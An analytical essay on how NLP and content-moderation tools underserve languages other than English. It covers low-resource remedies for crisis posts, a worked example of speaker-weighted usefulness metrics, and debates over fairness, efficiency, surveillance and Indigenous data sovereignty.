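Translation is a sensible choice when the facts in a post matter more than its tone and a good translator exists. It suits a Spanish request for a boat, for example, especially if the rescuers read English. Translation is a poor choice for irony or coded insults, and for languages like Tigrinya, where Ticona and Anastasopoulos found poor translations. Keeping the original next to the translation lets someone who speaks the language check it.

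For widely spoken languages, prompting a strong multilingual model with a written instruction is now the best first option. It needs no labelled posts, so a relief organisation can use it on the first day of a flood. Fine-tuning a smaller model makes sense when there are too many posts to send to an expensive one, or when a platform's rules are hard to explain in a prompt. A few hundred varied, labelled posts in the target language are a reasonable start, and labelled English posts can be added if there are fewer.

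Collecting thousands of posts takes too long for an emergency that has already begun. It suits platforms and research groups that will use the data for years, and languages in which the other two remedies fail. If a model's pretraining data included very little of the language, somebody will also have to collect ordinary text for pretraining.

Every remedy requires some labelled posts for testing, even if nobody trains on them. With 200 genuine requests for help, an organisation can estimate a recall of 70% to within about six percentage points. If hate speech makes up 0.5% of posts, a random sample would need about 40,000 posts to include 200 hateful ones.

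## Who is left out, and how to weigh it

Any organisation with a limited budget has to decide whose language to work on first. Critics of the dominance of English would give it conflicting advice because they are thinking of different people.

| Group | Example | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers of languages with almost no data | Kwangali, in Namibia | There is very little text to learn from |
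| Speakers of large languages with little data | Nigerian Pidgin, about 85 million speakers | Few developers have worked on it |
| Speakers of minority languages in rich countries | Kunwinjku, in northern Australia, about 2,000 speakers | Institutions run on English |
| People who speak a dialect or mix languages | African American English | Tools expect the standard variety |
| Users of unwritten or signed languages | Banjara, in India | Tools expect text |

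A language's number of speakers is a poor guide to how much work developers do on it. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii et al., 2026) counts the models for each of 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share them. Among languages with at least one model, those with ten times as many speakers tend to have only about twice as many models. Nigerian Pidgin has 10 models, and Chittagonian, with about 13 million speakers, has one. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with 31 million speakers.

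The count measures effort rather than quality, since some models list hundreds of languages that they handle badly, and the strongest commercial models aren't on the site. Pidgin speakers may be better served than the count of 10 suggests, because Pidgin takes most of its words from English.

In the United States and Australia, Occhini and colleagues class every language except English as left behind. This presumably refers to languages native to those countries, not Spanish or Chinese, because they place each language at a single point on the map. Minority languages in Finland do much better. North Saami has far more models than expected for its number of speakers, which Occhini and colleagues attribute to European Union support for minority languages.

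*A Material Lens on Coloniality in NLP* (Held, Harris and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies in which classifiers were more likely to mistake posts by speakers of African American English for hate speech or abuse. One cause is that annotators who don't speak the dialect misread it. Any tally of languages would miss this problem because it would count these speakers as fully served. Held and colleagues argue that these speakers have language technology imposed on them, whereas other groups have none.

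According to Leung's *Digital Multilingualism and Platform Governance*, more than a third of the world's languages have no written form. Bird (2020), in *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology*, objects to calling them "unwritten" because the word implies that their speakers need writing. Researchers working with a Banjara farming community collected speech instead of text to build a model that answers spoken questions about local agriculture.

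Signed languages get even less attention. American Sign Language has its own grammar and no widely used written form, so a deaf person who signs has to write posts in a second language or upload a video that a text classifier can't process.

More text would help Pidgin speakers but not signers. Speakers of African American English mainly need people who know the dialect to label posts.

### What an average hides

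Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, proposed a single score for how well a technology serves the world. They first rate its usefulness in each language, u, by dividing its performance by the best possible performance. They then average over languages, giving each language a weight, d, that depends on its number of speakers, n:

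d = n^τ / Σ n^τ

M = Σ d × u

The power τ (tau) is usually between 0 and 1. A language's weight is proportional to its number of speakers when τ is 1, and all languages have equal weight when τ is 0.

Suppose the world has three languages, with 900, 90 and 10 million speakers, and a tool for finding requests for help has a usefulness of 1.0 in the first, 0.6 in the second and 0 in the third. Weighted by speakers, the tool's average usefulness is 0.90 × 1.0 + 0.09 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0, or about 0.95. If the languages are weighted equally, the average is (1.0 + 0.6 + 0) / 3, or about 0.53.

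| τ | Weights of the three languages | Score | Weight of one speaker of the smallest language, relative to one of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.70, 0.22, 0.07 | 0.84 | 9.5 |
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.53 | 90 |

The tool is the same in every row, and 10 million people can't use it at all. The last column reflects a moral choice about how much weight to give each speaker. Everyone counts equally when τ is 1, but when τ is 0, a speaker of the smallest language counts 90 times as much as a speaker of the largest. That is hard to defend unless languages matter for some reason besides how many people use them.

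The choice of τ affects which project should come first. Perfecting the tool in the middle language would raise its usefulness by 0.4, while building a perfect tool in the smallest language would raise usefulness there by 1.0. The middle language has nine times as many speakers, so the two projects are worth the same when 9^τ × 0.4 = 1, or when τ is about 0.42. The middle language comes first if τ is higher than that, and the smallest if it is lower.

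The pattern is similar with real data. When τ is near 1, Blasi and colleagues' priorities include Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish. They shift to languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba at intermediate values, and to very small ones such as Warlpiri and North Saami near 0.

*Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022), a study of Indian languages, sets τ to 1 because it aims to measure the benefit to people. That seems right for disaster response, where every life should count equally, whatever language the person speaks. But the formula gives no priority to people who have no useful tool at all. Raising the tool's usefulness in the largest language from 0.9 to 1.0 would add 0.09 to the score, while giving the smallest language a perfect tool would add only 0.01. Lowering τ is a clumsy fix, because it favours small languages whether or not they are badly served.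 *GlobalBench* (2023), which tracks progress across languages, instead reports a separate measure of how evenly the technology serves them.

The score also depends on generous assumptions. A translation system with half the maximum score counts as half as useful as a perfect one, though for an evacuation order it might be useless. Blasi and colleagues acknowledge that the relation between performance and usefulness may not be so simple. They also assume that each language has a standard form acceptable to all its speakers, which they call an oversimplification. They were able to check this for spoken questions in Swahili, where usefulness was about 10% lower for coastal speakers in Tanzania than for speakers in Kenya. The figure for English does not show speakers of African American English separately.

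### Is equal service owed?

The argument from fairness is that a person's claim to be rescued, or protected from threats, doesn't depend on the language they speak. Leung accepts that nobody can provide equal service in 7,000 languages and proposes minimum standards for platforms instead. Each language would have a minimum number of human moderators relative to its users, and a platform that fell short would have to tell those users in their own language.

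Leung would also require platforms to offer their menus and rules in any language that enough people use. Otherwise a company could avoid its duties to a language's speakers by dropping support for that language. A threshold like this protects speakers of Amharic better than speakers of Kunwinjku, who are far fewer, so the smallest groups could still be left unprotected.

It is also hard to decide who owes the service. A university researcher who studies English sarcasm hasn't wronged anyone in Ethiopia. People have a much stronger claim against a platform that already operates in their country and earns money from their posts, or against a government warning its own residents about a flood. Human rights treaties mostly bind states, and the UN's principles for companies aren't legally enforceable. These gaps are a reason to change the law, but they don't show that Facebook owed Burmese speakers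 nothing.

### Is English-only research bad science?

Bender complained that tests on English can't show that a method works for language in general. The problem affects even basic tasks like counting words. Dombrowski and Burns (2023) point out in *Debates in the Digital Humanities 2023* that one Turkish word can correspond to about fifteen English words, and that programs for splitting Chinese text disagree about where words begin. Students who put such texts into tools designed for English can get misleading results without knowing why.

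Adding languages to a test doesn't always help. XQuAD, a well-known question-answering test in many languages, is a translation of an English one. Held and colleagues found that 13 of its 47 source Wikipedia articles are mainly about North America, 11 about Europe and one about Africa.

The best reply to the scientific argument is that much of NLP is engineering, and a team that builds an English spam filter makes no claim about Turkish. General methods developed largely on English have also worked for other languages, as with the emotion classifiers for Hausa. The scientific argument is therefore decisive against researchers who claim more than their evidence supports, but they can answer it by narrowing their claims.

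It also leads to a different choice of languages than the argument about fairness does. To find out whether a method depends on features of English, a researcher should test it on languages with very different grammar, even if few people speak them. Nigerian Pidgin would be a poor choice for that purpose, despite its 85 million speakers.

### Is it efficient to concentrate on English?

English has over 1.5 billion speakers, and work on English often improves results in other languages. If it costs much more to build a tool for each small language, money spent on English might help more people.

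This is a good argument for having started with English but a weaker one for continuing, which should be judged by how much the next project adds. According to Occhini and colleagues, developers have added as many as 50,000 English models to Hugging Face in a year, and one more adds little. In the three-language example, usefulness in the largest language is already 1.0, so further work on that language can't raise the score at any value of τ unless it also helps the other languages.

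People who read English may still write in another language. For example, someone in northern Nigeria who follows the news in English may ask for a boat in Hausa.

*Must NLP be Extractive?* (Bird, 2024) makes a more persuasive argument from efficiency. About 500 languages have institutional support, including schools and standard spelling. The other 6,500 or so are mainly spoken, and their speakers deal with outsiders in a "contact language" shared with their neighbours. People who want to know something in their local language ask an elder, not a search engine. Bird therefore thinks developers should build translation and speech recognition for contact languages and take a different approach to the rest.

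In northern Nigeria the contact language is often Hausa, and elsewhere in the country it may be Pidgin. So the argument, if applied consistently, is a reason to move money from English to some of the large languages that developers have neglected.

Bird's approach would still fail people who don't speak the contact language well. These people are probably often old or have had little schooling. The approach also draws heavily on Bird's work in Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, including a settlement of about 50 people, so it may not suit a language like Chittagonian, which has millions of speakers, many of them presumably online.

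### When inclusion does harm

Software has to recognise Hausa before it can find requests for help written in Hausa. A government can use the same technique to find speakers of a language it wants to suppress. Leung reports that Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, warned people streaming in minority languages to switch to Mandarin or be cut off. The company also came under pressure to build software that would detect Uyghur and cut off its speakers automatically.

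One reply is that a determined government can build such software itself, so researchers who hold back mainly deprive everyone else. That is convincing for Arabic or Hausa, but less so for a small persecuted group whose language might have only one public dataset.

Including a language for only some purposes carries its own risk. Leung describes a German train on which the notice of passengers' rights was only in German, while the warning about fines for fare dodging was also in Turkish. The sociolinguist Philipp Angermeyer calls this "punitive multilingualism". Similarly, in 2021 Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew.

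Other objections concern who controls the data. OpenAI trained its speech recognition model Whisper, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that 1,381 of those hours were in te reo Māori, the Māori language. Staff of Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, responded in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). They ask where the developers of such systems got Indigenous data and who gave them the right to build on it (quoted in Willison, 2023, *8th February 2023*).

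Te Hiku Media develops its own language technology. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), also from the broadcaster, argue in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* that community leadership reduces the risk of bias, surveillance and inaccurate data. Inaccurate data should matter even to a developer who doesn't care about sovereignty. The dispute continues, and in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026), the technologist Amber Craig says that Māori data should stay in Māori hands.

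Bird's 2020 paper connects these complaints to the reasons languages disappear. Australian schools once punished children for speaking Aboriginal languages, and outsiders who now treat those languages as raw data are again taking decisions about them away from their speakers. Bird, who spent years building tools to record endangered languages, found little evidence that recording had saved any. In this view, a community has the right to develop its language with outside help, refuse that help, or let the language fall out of use.

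Held and colleagues add that powerful countries tend to study a language when it suits them, a pattern they call "interest convergence". Research surged on languages of the Soviet Union between 1960 and 1980 and on Middle Eastern languages in the 2000s, without a matching rise in researchers based in those regions. The US Defense Department's funding of LORELEI fits the pattern. Data collected for military reasons can still help a relief worker, but the funding may stop when the sponsor's interests change.

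The hardest question for the sovereignty argument is who speaks for a community. Taiuru, a Māori writer on technology, calls Māori "perhaps the biggest culprit" in commercialising the language, and complains that people object only when outsiders threaten a Māori business. In Guatemala, Facebook and Microsoft recruited young K'ichee' speakers as translators without consulting the elders. According to Leung, the young people saw their fluency as a skill they could sell, while the elders saw the language as sacred and belonging to everyone.

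Community control makes most sense for small groups with recognised authorities, whereas no council can consent on behalf of 80 million Hausa speakers. For a language that size, more realistic protections are individual consent, fair pay for annotators and some local control over how others use the data. These concerns don't justify a focus on English, since English speakers' posts can also be taken without consent.

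### Is "English against the rest" the right division?

Occhini and colleagues found that English has about ten times as many models as the overall pattern would predict, even though that pattern is already very unequal.

Among languages other than English, speakers' wealth matters a great deal. Blasi and colleagues found that the approximate economic output of a language's speakers predicted the number of NLP papers on it much better than the number of speakers did. Official status seems to matter too. When languages are ranked by their number of models on Hugging Face, the number starts to fall much more steeply after about the 116th language, and nearly all the languages above that point are official languages of a state or international body.

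Region also affects who does the research. Held and colleagues estimate that African and South American institutions each account for about 0.3% of papers on new models, although the two regions have 16% of the world's internet users. In *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* (Tint, 2026), a sample of 750 prominent NLP researchers includes two at African institutions.

English's share of research can't show any of this. Suppose English accounts for half of all mentions in papers, and the number of other languages sharing the rest equally grows from ten to a hundred. Entropy, the measure of diversity that Joshi and colleagues used, rises from 1.84 to 3.00. But equality, measured as entropy divided by its maximum for that number of languages, falls from 0.77 to 0.65. Held and colleagues found that diversity in NLP research has risen over the decades, while equality by this measure has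 not risen significantly.

NLP tools don't serve all varieties of English equally well either. Hate speech detectors score very differently on English tweets from different countries. Dombrowski and Burns note that scholars of premodern English lack tools, just as scholars of other languages do.

Dividing languages into English and all others is therefore a fair description of what researchers study, but a bad way to decide whom to help, because it groups Finnish with Kwangali, and African American English with the language of the Wall Street Journal. Anyone building a flood-response system for northern Nigeria would learn more by testing it separately on Hausa, Pidgin, Nigerian English, and posts that mix languages.
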